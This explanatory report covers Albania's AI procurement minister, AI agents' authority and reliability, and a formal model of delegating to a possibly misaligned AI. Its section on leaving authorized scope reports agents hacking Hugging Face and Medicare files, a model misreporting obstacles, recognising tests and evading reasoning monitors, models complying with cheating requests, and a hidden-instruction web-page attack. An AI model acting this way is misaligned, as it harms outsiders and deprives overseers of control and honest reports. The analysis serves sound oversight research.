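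### Reported gains

Diella has not evaluated any tenders, so it can't have made them fairer, but the press has credited it with doing so. *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, an article on the Koha news site that relays a New York Times report from January 2026, attributes the finding to experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations, who supposedly said that the AI ministry had made tender decisions more efficient and impartial.

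The claim does not appear in the experts' own text, a joint brief by six researchers from four think tanks, including the Council. *Albania's EU Accession Sprint* (Zweers, Bechev and colleagues, 2025) describes Albania as the first country to install an AI minister "to enhance the efficiency and impartiality" of procurement decisions, and adds in the same sentence that compliance with EU standards remains uneven. The quoted phrase states the purpose of the appointment, and the brief contains no data on whether the government achieved it. The researchers visited Tirana from October 5 to 7, 2025, less than four weeks after Rama's announcement, so they could hardly have measured an effect. Koha may have introduced the error when it summarised or translated the Times article.

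The government has published some figures on its tenders, but they cover tenders that officials ran without AI. Rama told the 2026 press conference that 23.5% of Albanian contracts had only one bidder, against an EU average of 32.3%, and that the average tender attracted 3.7 bids, against 3.2 in the EU. If those figures are right, Albania's officials were already attracting more competition than the EU average, and any later claim that the AI system improved procurement should be compared with that record.

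### Who is legally responsible

Diella is a minister in name only. DW reports that when President Bajram Begaj approved the 16-member cabinet on September 15, 2025, his decree did not list Diella. Article 2 of the decree gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". According to DW, the constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person, someone who can deliberate, vote and answer for the result. Three days after the decree, Rama had a video shown in parliament in which the avatar said it was constitutional, and opposition members walked out.

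In a speech published by the Albanian Government, Rama said that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using information provided by Diella. Under this plan, Diella would therefore make recommendations, and a group of officials would keep the formal authority to award contracts.

Procurement commissions could still lose much of the real authority. Rama expects AI to draft the specifications and to review and evaluate the offers. A commission that receives a finished ranking of eight bids, each hundreds of pages long, may only have time to approve it, like the overloaded principal in Aghion and Tirole's model.

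It isn't clear who would be liable if the software made a mistake. Albania amended its procurement law in 2024 to allow AI in several parts of the process, but Brojka found that the amendments don't specify which institution is responsible for the system's faults.

EU law may not fill this gap, even once Albania has to follow it. DW writes that the EU's AI Act classifies such systems as high-risk, but Brojka explains that a system may fall outside that category if it only does preparatory work that a human later reviews. A government could describe a ranking as preparatory even if its commissions approved every ranking they received.

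### The argument for software

Rama's case for Diella is that "she has no personal interests" and needs no pay, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable*. He has also called Albania "a country of cousins", where it is hard to be completely fair. The argument is serious because an official may have a brother-in-law at a bidding firm, or may need a favour from its owner next year, while a program has no relatives and no use for a bribe. A program can also apply one formula to every bid and record each step, whereas a commission may leave only the minutes its members chose to write.

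Software might also force officials to be more exact. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed suggested replacing vague grades such as "sufficient" with numerical criteria, which give a biased evaluator less discretion.

But even if a program treats all the bids it receives alike, the people who control it can choose the rules, the records or the bidders to suit one firm.

### Rigging a tender that software scores fairly

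Rigging can start with the *specification*, the description of what the state wants and who may supply it. Suppose a ministry needs 500 laptops and five firms could deliver them. An official adds a condition that the supplier must have filled three orders of at least 400 laptops for Albanian ministries in the past two years, which only his friend's firm has done. Software that applies this condition correctly will reject the other four firms.

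If AI drafted the specification, as Rama plans, the official would have to add his condition openly, and an auditor could find it by comparing the draft with the final version. But somebody still has to enter what the ministry needs, and the software has to learn from earlier tenders. Brojka warns that a model trained on contracts won through hidden corruption would keep favoring the same suppliers. The condition about past orders could then appear in new drafts even if nobody requested it.

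The next opportunity is the choice of criteria. A common way to combine price and quality is

$$S = 100(1-w)\,\frac{p_{\min}}{p} + w\,q$$

where $S$ is a bid's score, $p$ its price, $p_{\min}$ the lowest price anyone has offered, $q$ its quality mark out of 100, and $w$ the weight given to quality. Two invented firms show how much depends on $w$.

| | Price | Quality mark | Score if quality counts 40% | Score if quality counts 50% |
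|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €10 million | 70 | 88.0 | 85.0 |
| Firm B | €12 million | 90 | 86.0 | 86.7 |

Firm B wins whenever quality counts for more than about 45%. Both weights are easy to defend, so an official who can guess what the two firms will offer can pick the winner by choosing the weight before either has bid, even if everyone who does the scoring is honest. A government could make this harder by fixing one weight for each type of purchase years in advance, though it would lose some flexibility.

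Automation will probably help most with supplying documents. Rama says Diella will collect each firm's records from more than 40 public registries, so that firms no longer have to gather paperwork and officials can no longer tamper with it. An official who wanted to exclude a firm could then no longer deliberately lose its tax certificate, but he could look for somebody able to edit the tax register. One false debt there would keep the firm out of every tender until it got the entry corrected. Even accurate registries may omit what matters most. For example, they may show that a builder finished a road on time but not that it cracked a year later.

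Software has its clearest advantage over a bribed official when scoring bids, but its scores still need testing. Language models asked to choose between job applicants often changed their choice when researchers changed the order of the applicants, and a procurement office would have to check for the same fault when a model compares bids. It would also have to control who can use the model. Someone with private access could run a friend's draft bid through it repeatedly and rewrite the weak parts, and the official evaluation would then give that bid an accurate high score.

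Fair scoring can't make up for false competition. If three firms with the same secret owner bid €12 million, €12.5 million and €13 million for work worth €9 million, the software will choose the cheapest bid and the state will overpay by a third. A human commission that looked only at this tender would probably do the same. Software that searched thousands of tenders for firms that always lose to each other might catch them. Brojka describes such tools, including Alice, which Brazil's government auditors use to detect fraud, and an early-warning system from Spain. Both flag suspicious tenders for people to investigate. Academics developed the Spanish system, so it doesn't depend on the honesty of the office running the tender.

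A losing firm can appeal. The 2024 amendments allow software to freeze a tender when somebody files a complaint and unfreeze it after the response, which would stop an official from signing the contract in the meantime. But if somebody threatened the firm's owner into withdrawing the complaint, the software would follow its rules by recording the withdrawal and releasing the tender.

Making one stage incorruptible therefore achieves less than it seems to. If each of these five stages independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is

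$$1 - 0.95^5 = 23\%$$

and perfectly honest scoring would lower it only to $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%. It would fall by less if people who used to bribe the scorers turned to whoever writes the specification.

Even so, removing corruption from the scoring could be worthwhile. Specifications and weights are public, so rivals and journalists can object to a suspicious condition before anyone bids, but they can't watch a commission compare the bids.

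Albania has moved ministries' tenders to a single Central Purchasing Operator, which the planned AI system would serve. This removes many ministers and officials from the process, and Rama says a lack of expertise in the ministries caused many of the earlier failings. But centralisation also adds risk, because someone who controlled the shared system's settings could influence every contract, whereas bribing one ministry's commission secured only one.

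Albania's government makes some deals without a tender, so software that evaluates bids has no effect on them. Zweers and colleagues report that Albania bypassed procurement procedures when it granted strategic investor status to Jared Kushner's investment company for a luxury resort on Sazan Island.

### The prosecution of AKSHI's leaders

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) placed AKSHI's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that SPAK suspects both of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. The prosecutors accuse two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, of leading the group.

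According to SPAK, the group secured wins for favoured companies by setting criteria unlawfully and frightening rivals into dropping their appeals (Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*). SPAK also suspects other businessmen of entering tenders as sham competitors. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) relays findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists. Prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. They also allege that officials took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes.

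None of this has been proved in court. By August 2026 the two officials had been charged with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone. Police arrested Agasi at the end of that month, and in October Karçanaj still had to report to SPAK twice a month, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtuesja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj del pas 3 orësh nga SPAK!*. The only denial that Tirana Times reports is an earlier one, in which Agasi rejected claims that he had links to Rama, and it does not address the charges. Rama said of the case, "we have to wait and see".

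The charges concern AKSHI's tenders, but the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development, so the charges are not evidence that anyone manipulated Diella. They matter because the alleged methods would have worked just as well with a scorer that could not be corrupted. SPAK alleges that the group fixed the criteria before the scoring, supplied false competitors, and silenced the losers afterwards.

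Fake bidders would also make the government's figures look better. A tender with one genuine bidder and two fake ones counts as having three bids, so a high average number of bids is only reassuring if the bidders are independent.

Alfapress' *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest* also raises the worry that somebody could program an AI minister to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Andi Hoxhaj, an anti-corruption expert at King's College London, answered that "only time will tell", but noted that the government had not interfered with the investigation of AKSHI. The government has since moved some of the agency's work to a new state-owned company, Albanian Digital Solutions. New managers may be more honest, but the prime minister remains responsible for the virtual minister, and his government awards the contracts that the virtual minister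 is meant to keep free of corruption.

Rama responds that losing bidders will be able to check every page of the process by hand. This could be a strong safeguard, because they have the motive and the knowledge to find mistakes. They would need the exact rules and software version used at the time, a log that the system's operator can't edit, and an appeal body independent of the operator and the government. DW reported in October 2025 that the government had not disclosed Diella's training data or who supervised the system. The police and the courts would also need to protect losing bidders from threats.

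### The Emirates' plan

Albania gave one AI system the title of minister but has apparently delegated no tender decisions to it. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a much broader plan, to run half of its government services on AI agents within two years.

The share of services handled by AI agents is a poor measure of how much authority a government has delegated, because an agent that books appointments counts the same as one that refuses building permits. A government could reach 50% by automating only the simplest services, which might do little harm and spare people a lot of queuing. But a deadline also gives officials a reason to hand over harder decisions before anyone has compared the agents with the staff they replace or tested whether they are reliable enough to act alone. Robodebt's managers had a similar incentive when they measured success by the number of reviews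 completed. Under a safer target, a service would count only after its agents had done as well as the staff on the same cases and people refused by an agent could appeal.

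## AI agents permitted to act on their own

A charity might ask an AI agent to organise a conference for 80 people. The agent would look for hotels, write to them, compare their offers, pay a deposit and book the guests' trains. It would choose each step based on what had happened so far, and most of these choices would take effect before anyone at the charity saw them.

The charity has to give the agent a goal (a two-day conference in York in May), tools (a web browser and an email program), accounts (the charity's mailbox and bank card) and a budget (£20,000). It also has to set an *authorized scope*, the actions the agent is permitted to take, which may be fewer than those it is able to take. For example, the charity may permit the agent to write to hotels but not to read the letters from donors in the same mailbox.

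The charity can keep the agent away from those letters by telling it not to open them, which works only if the agent obeys, or by giving it a new mailbox that contains no letters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, points out that a popular standard for connecting models to tools gives them full use of each tool, with no built-in way to limit an agent to, say, reading certain files. Unless an organisation adds such limits itself, the agent's instructions are the only limit on how it uses a tool.

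An obedient agent can still act against its owner's interests if someone else gives it instructions. A hotel's web page could contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to forward their owners' emails. Tomašev and colleagues call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent misuses accounts it is authorized to use.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the *time horizon*, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR tries each agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

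$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the time at which that chance is 50%, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is not how long an agent works, since agents usually finish several times faster than people.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. But its 80% horizon was only 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). An employer who wanted the model to succeed four times out of five would have to give it tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completes half the time. If the 50% horizon was exactly 16 hours, the two figures determine the curve relating task length to success rate, and one can extend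 it to estimate the horizons at higher success rates.

| Success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes |
| 90% | About 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 99% | About 4 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations, and the final one is especially rough. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems, so a smooth curve is a poor guide in that range. But even if the true 99% horizon were half an hour, the 16-hour figure would be very little evidence of whether a company could let the model run its payroll unattended.

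The 16-hour figure is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above that level are unreliable with the tasks it was using. In a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that errors in timing the human experts could move a horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. However, the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

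An agent with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each attempt at the mixed third, a second attempt at every task would raise its success rate from 50% to 58%, compared with 75% if it had an even chance on every attempt at every task. More attempts could not raise the rate above about 67%, because it would still fail at the remaining third. An employer with the same kind of task every week can therefore find out by testing whether the agent reliably does it, but can't expect an agent to succeed at every task by retrying.

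A stricter test requires the right answer every time. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives the company's own results on questions about real spreadsheets and reports. Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If the questions were all equally hard, a model that was right 91% of the time would get the same score.

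### Mistakes over a hundred steps

Long tasks give small mistakes many chances to occur. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

$$0.99^{100} = 37\%$$

But agents can also notice mistakes and fix them. If an agent makes a mistake on a share $\varepsilon$ of its $n$ steps and repairs a share $r$ of those mistakes in time, its chance of success becomes

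$$\left(1 - \varepsilon(1-r)\right)^{n}$$

An agent that still makes mistakes at the same rate, $\varepsilon = 1\%$, completes 61% of 100-step tasks if it repairs half of its mistakes and 90% if it repairs nine in ten. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced time horizons, attributes their growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

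Some mistakes can't be repaired. If the charity's agent drafts an invitation with the wrong date, it can correct the draft, but once it has emailed all 80 guests, some of them may book the wrong train. If 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible and the agent repairs nine in ten mistakes on the others, its chance of success falls from 90% to 83%. A person who checked only those 10 steps and caught every mistake in them would raise it to 91%. Results on software tasks may therefore overstate how well an agent will do when it works with customers or money, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit.

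### Judgement, real work and how much people hand over

Most jobs are messier than METR's original tasks, which are self-contained, clearly specified and scorable by computer. METR found that agents did worse on less tidy tasks, and much worse when people judged their work as a whole. METR also compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. An experienced employee might work faster, so a task that METR counts as two hours long can be a short task for her.

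Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, they added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one of these, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

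Results from real offices are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site, summarises figures OpenAI has published on its own researchers' use of agents. Agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of a model, but in only 25% when writing the code that runs models for users.

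In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He writes that the length of real tasks OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. He is probably right about the gap, but his evidence that it is widening is weaker. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If researchers gave agents harder problems once they handled the easy ones well, the success rate would understate the progress.

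OpenAI's researchers handed over a lot of work despite these failure rates. The agents' daily work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days, or about 46 hours. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16. A researcher who spent eight hours checking a day's agent work would have ten and a half minutes for each hour of it, so the agents must in practice have much of the authority over details.

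These people build AI for a living, and other users may be more cautious. The figures also measure how long agents work, not what they are allowed to do. An agent that spends eight hours running experiments on an isolated computer has less authority than one that spends ten seconds sending a payment. The share of consequential actions that agents take without prior approval would better measure the autonomy people grant them.

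### Leaving the authorized scope

An agent that completes every task may still do things its users have forbidden. If the charity's agent read the donors' letters, it might discover that one donor owned a hotel and get a large discount for the conference. A test that measured only the price would count this as a success. A more capable agent finds more ways to reach its goal, and some of them will be outside its scope. Developers therefore have to test separately whether an agent stays within its scope.

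Several incidents in 2026 showed the difference. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, so they were probably still pursuing their assigned task, but by means nobody had authorized.

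In September, SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* that an OpenAI agent had opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. People whose records a government holds have no say in whether an American company runs an agent. The company can decide how much risk to accept for itself, but it can't consent to risk on behalf of outsiders.

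Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The testing worked as it should, since OpenAI found the fault before the public had access. The case also confirms that a company can have a model good enough to sell and still be unable to trust it to act within limits.

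OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks after the news of the shelving. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes from the model's system card, its safety report. The new model behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most tests, including long tasks with tools, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. For the charity, this could mean a message saying that the hotel was booked, without mentioning that it had no step-free rooms. A manager supervising four agents depends on such messages.

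The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both make it harder to establish that an agent stays within scope. By the same rule of thumb as for driverless cars, an agent that never leaves its scope in 3,000 independent tests could still do so in as many as one in 1,000 tasks, so a firm that gave it 10,000 tasks a month might see ten breaches. This estimate assumes that the agent behaves the same way at work as in tests, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart.

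Some breaches of scope are misunderstandings. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted and often does more than the user asked, though this is one commentator's impression. An agent could also leave its scope because it is misaligned, pursuing aims that conflict with those of the people who delegated the task. Economists have begun to model this possibility formally.

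### Whether people cheat more when they delegate

The person giving the orders may also be the one with bad intentions. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them.

The researchers used a well-known test of honesty. Participants rolled a die in private ten times and reported each result, earning one cent for a reported 1, two cents for a 2, and so on. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and one who always reported a 6 would earn 60. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to report them in one of three ways. Some of those using a machine wrote a rule stating what to report for each number. Others chose whether the machine would learn from a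 set of example reports that was honest, partly dishonest or entirely dishonest. The rest set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | About 95% |
| By writing a rule for the machine | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | About 15% |

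Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. Köbis and colleagues argue that vaguer instructions make cheating feel less wrong. Somebody who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the machine, without having to admit to herself that she is lying, as she would if she wrote "if the die shows 2, report 6". The main results were the same when the researchers relabelled the dial, and when they analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. These checks help answer the objection that a participant who set the dial near the middle didn't think of it as asking for a lie.

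A second study with 801 people let participants in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did under each method of giving instructions, and they were about as dishonest as those required to delegate in the first study. So the effect doesn't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

People now mostly instruct AI systems in ordinary language, so the researchers then asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than humans. When the instructions asked for full cheating, the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Many human agents reported honestly instead, although they earned less by refusing to cheat.

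A further experiment used a tax task instead of the die task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had to declare their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. On average, they told machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. The models complied with about 60% of requests to declare nothing. Across both tasks, human agents complied with about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully.

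Out of 1,000 such requests, human agents would carry out 250 to 400, and these models 600 to 950. Employees' refusal to follow dishonest orders is a form of control that an organisation can lose without noticing, because productivity measures don't include it. In Australia, a staff member told a journalist about faults in Robodebt that managers had not disclosed. The Albanian argument that software takes no bribes also looks weaker if the software readily cheats for whoever is entitled to instruct it.

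Köbis and colleagues added warnings to try to stop the models from complying. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best when placed at the end of the user's instructions. But a company can't write a separate ban for every possible kind of fraud. The four models are now old, and the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. The findings about the dial and the examples are likely to last longer, because they concern people's behavior.

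The simplest remedy may be to let people do the task themselves. After trying both that and delegation, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. That preference may not hold for tasks more tedious than rolling a die, such as filling in a tax return.

### Matching authority to the task

Tomašev and colleagues propose deciding task by task how much authority an agent gets. Of the eleven task characteristics they list, three matter most here: stakes (how bad a failure would be), reversibility (how far somebody could undo the result), and verifiability (how easily somebody could check it). An agent would have standing permission to do routine tasks with low stakes and reversible results. For high-stakes tasks, it would get access only when needed and only until the task ended, with a person's approval where appropriate.

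The charity could apply the idea as follows.

| Task | Stakes | Reversible? | Easy to check? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hotel prices | Low | Yes | Yes | Act alone |
| Email 80 guests | Medium | No | Yes | Act after approval |
| Pay a £5,000 deposit | High | No | Yes | Act after approval |
| Choose the main speaker | High | Until the invitation goes out | No | Suggest names only |

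A rough calculation explains the pattern. A check before the agent acts is worth its cost if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $d$ the chance that the checker notices, $L$ the loss that nobody could undo afterwards, and $c$ the cost of checking. If 2% of deposits go to the wrong hotel and a checker notices 80% of those mistakes, checking a £5,000 payment saves £80 on average for a few minutes' work. When a result is hard to verify, $d$ is small and approval achieves little, however high the stakes. The charity should then make the decision itself instead of signing off on the agent's choice.

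Much of the proposal concerns agents that pass work to other agents. An agent that hired another to book trains could pass on only the permissions that job required. Each agent would be responsible for the work of those it hired. At certain points in a long chain, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for new authority. If an agent's record suddenly worsened, the system would cancel its access everywhere.

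Tomašev and colleagues also propose that an agent stop and ask when a request is permitted but its purpose is unclear. They borrow the term *zone of indifference* for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking. Current models, they argue, do almost anything that doesn't trigger a safety filter. The models that misreported die rolls fit that description.

None of this has experimental support yet. The proposal includes no trial and no numerical thresholds, so two firms could follow it and give the same agent very different powers. An agent's reputation would determine how much freedom it gets, but the researchers admit that an agent could build up a good record by accepting only easy tasks. They also note that people who receive too many requests for approval start to approve them automatically. They suggest asking for approval only when stakes or uncertainty are high,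 but nobody has measured how many requests a person can handle well.

Another of their principles is to split a task until somebody can verify every part, but the task can still fail even if every part passes. For example, the 80 train tickets might all be valid and the hotel booking correct, but the trains might arrive the day after the conference.

Classifying actions in advance is hard too. When an agent opens a file on a health portal, nobody can undo the loss of privacy, but a simple rule might treat the action as reversible and allow it because it changes nothing on the portal. Tomašev and colleagues list the sensitivity of information as a separate characteristic, which would catch this case if whoever set the permissions knew what the files contained.

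A company could test the proposal fairly cheaply by randomly giving some teams' agents fixed permissions and other teams' agents permissions that depend on the task. It could then compare how much work the agents complete, how often they act outside their scope, and how many hours staff spend on approvals. OpenAI's researchers, most of whom already run at least four agents at a time, would be a good group to start with.

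## A formal model of delegating to an AI that may be misaligned

An organisation may have to decide how much authority to give an AI system without knowing whether it is misaligned, particularly now that some models show signs of recognising when they are being tested. In *Friend or Foe*, the economists Fudenberg and Liang (2026) work out how to limit the damage a misaligned system could do while keeping some of the benefit of a trustworthy one.

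In a June 2026 revision of their paper, Fudenberg and Liang explain that extra data usually help a system that merely makes mistakes, but a misaligned system can use the same data to do more harm. For example, it could use medical records that show who would benefit from an operation to select patients who wouldn't. The system need not be malicious or conscious to do this.

### Choosing 40 patients out of 100

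In the model, a hospital decides who gets a risky treatment. Treating someone who benefits counts as +1, treating someone who is harmed counts as −1, and not treating someone counts as 0. The hospital knows what share of each group would benefit, but not which people. An AI can see more about each patient, such as scans and laboratory results, but the hospital doesn't know how these relate to the treatment's success.

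The hospital has two safeguards. It can fix how many people in each group the AI treats, and it can choose which data the AI sees. Fixing the number is practical because a hospital can count its operations even if it can't judge whether each one was right. With the numbers fixed, the AI still has all the real authority over who in each group gets the treatment.

Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the hospital can treat everybody, which gives 40 − 60 = −20, or nobody, which gives 0. It therefore treats nobody.

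Now suppose the hospital does not restrict the data, which might reveal exactly who would benefit, and tells the AI to choose 40 people. A helpful AI picks the 40 who would benefit, for a total of +40. A hostile AI picks 40 of the 60 who would not, for −40. If the hospital lets the AI choose only 10 people, the total can range from +10 to −10. Each unit of possible gain comes with one unit of possible loss, and Fudenberg and Liang prove that this holds whatever the group's success rate.

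They call the best available combinations of gain and risk the *risk-reward frontier*. On this frontier, the hospital can improve the best case only by making the worst case worse. In this example the frontier is a straight line, so compromise has no advantage. A hospital that cares more about the worst case should ignore the AI, and one that cares more about the best case should let it choose all 40.

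Without the fixed number, a hostile AI could treat all 60 people who would not benefit, for a total of −60, while the best case would still be +40.

### Limiting evidence of harm

The hospital can get better terms by restricting the data so that nobody's chance of benefit can appear to be below 20%. This also limits how many people the data can identify as certain to benefit. If there are $n$ of them and everyone else has a 20% chance, the total must still come to 40:

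$$n + 0.2\,(100-n) = 40$$

so $n$ is 25, and the hospital lets the AI choose 25 people.

A blood test could produce these numbers. Suppose it is positive for 25 people, all of whom would benefit from treatment, and negative for 75, of whom 15 would benefit. A helpful AI treats the 25 people with positive results, for a total of +25. A hostile AI treats 25 people with negative results. On average, 5 of them benefit and 20 don't, for a total of −15.

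With unrestricted data and the same limit of 25 people, the range would be +25 to −25, so the restriction removes 10 units of possible loss. But it also prevents even a helpful AI from finding the other 15 people who would benefit. Letting the AI treat 40 people wouldn't solve this, because it would have to add 15 people with negative results, of whom only 3 would benefit on average. The best case would fall to +16, and the worst case would be −24.

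The restriction works because a helpful AI and a hostile one need different information. Treatment is unlikely to help this group, so the hospital treats nobody by default, and a helpful AI only has to find the patients who would benefit. It doesn't need to know which of the others would certainly do badly, since they will go untreated anyway. A hostile AI needs that information to select the patients who would do worst if treated. Fudenberg and Liang find that when a group's success rate is below 50%, the hospital should never limit how strongly the data can indicate benefit, but may want to limit how strongly they can indicate harm.

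When more than 50% of people would benefit, the advice is reversed. If 60 of 100 people would benefit, the hospital treats everybody by default, for +20, and the AI chooses whom to leave out. A hostile AI would leave out people who are sure to benefit, so the hospital limits the evidence of benefit. If nobody's chance can appear to be above 80% and the AI leaves out 25 people, the result lies between +5 and +45, which is again between 15 below the default and 25 above it.

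Organisations already restrict inputs for privacy or fairness, for example by banning a variable or replacing exact ages with broad bands. But this safeguard requires more, because the hospital must know that no combination of the remaining data could reveal a chance below 20%, even though it doesn't know how those data relate to success. Fudenberg and Liang acknowledge that their limits are abstract and leave deriving them from real datasets to future work. This may be the biggest obstacle to using the model, because a capable AI might find something in a scan that nobody expected to be there.

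### How much the worst case should count

Fudenberg and Liang assume that the hospital gives a weight $\eta$ to the worst case and the rest to the best case, and maximises

$$(1-\eta) \times \text{best case} + \eta \times \text{worst case}$$

For a group whose success rate $p$ is at most 50%, the lowest chance of benefit that the data should be able to show is

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{2\eta}}$$

when $\eta$ lies between $(1-p)/2$ and $1/(2(1-p))$. Below that range the hospital should leave the data unrestricted, and above it the hospital should ignore the AI. For the group in which 40 of 100 would benefit, this gives the following choices.

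| Weight on the worst case | Lowest chance the data may show | People the AI chooses | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% or less | No limit | 40 | +40 | −40 |
| 47% | 20% | 25 | +25 | −15 |
| 53% | 25% | 20 | +20 | −10 |
| 68% | 33% | 10 | +10 | −3 |
| 83% or more | AI ignored | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A hospital that could only fix the number of patients would ignore the AI at any weight above 50%, but restricting the data makes some delegation sensible even for a fairly cautious hospital.

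*Friend or Foe* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, suggests reading the weight as the probability that the AI is hostile. This is too optimistic, because the best case also assumes that the data are as useful as possible. If the blood test were worthless, a helpful AI with orders to treat 25 people would have to pick them blindly. Ten would benefit and 15 wouldn't, for a total of −5. The hospital could avoid this by setting a maximum instead of an exact number. A helpful AI could then treat nobody, and a hostile one could do no more damage than before.

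### Which groups to hand over first

In the paper's example, treatment would help 52% of patients aged 18–39, 70% of those aged 40–75 and 10% of those over 75. A hospital that gives little weight to the worst case relies on the AI for all three groups. By the paper's formulas, as that weight rises, the hospital stops relying on the AI for the over-75s at about 56%, for those aged 40–75 at about 71%, and for the youngest group at about 96%.

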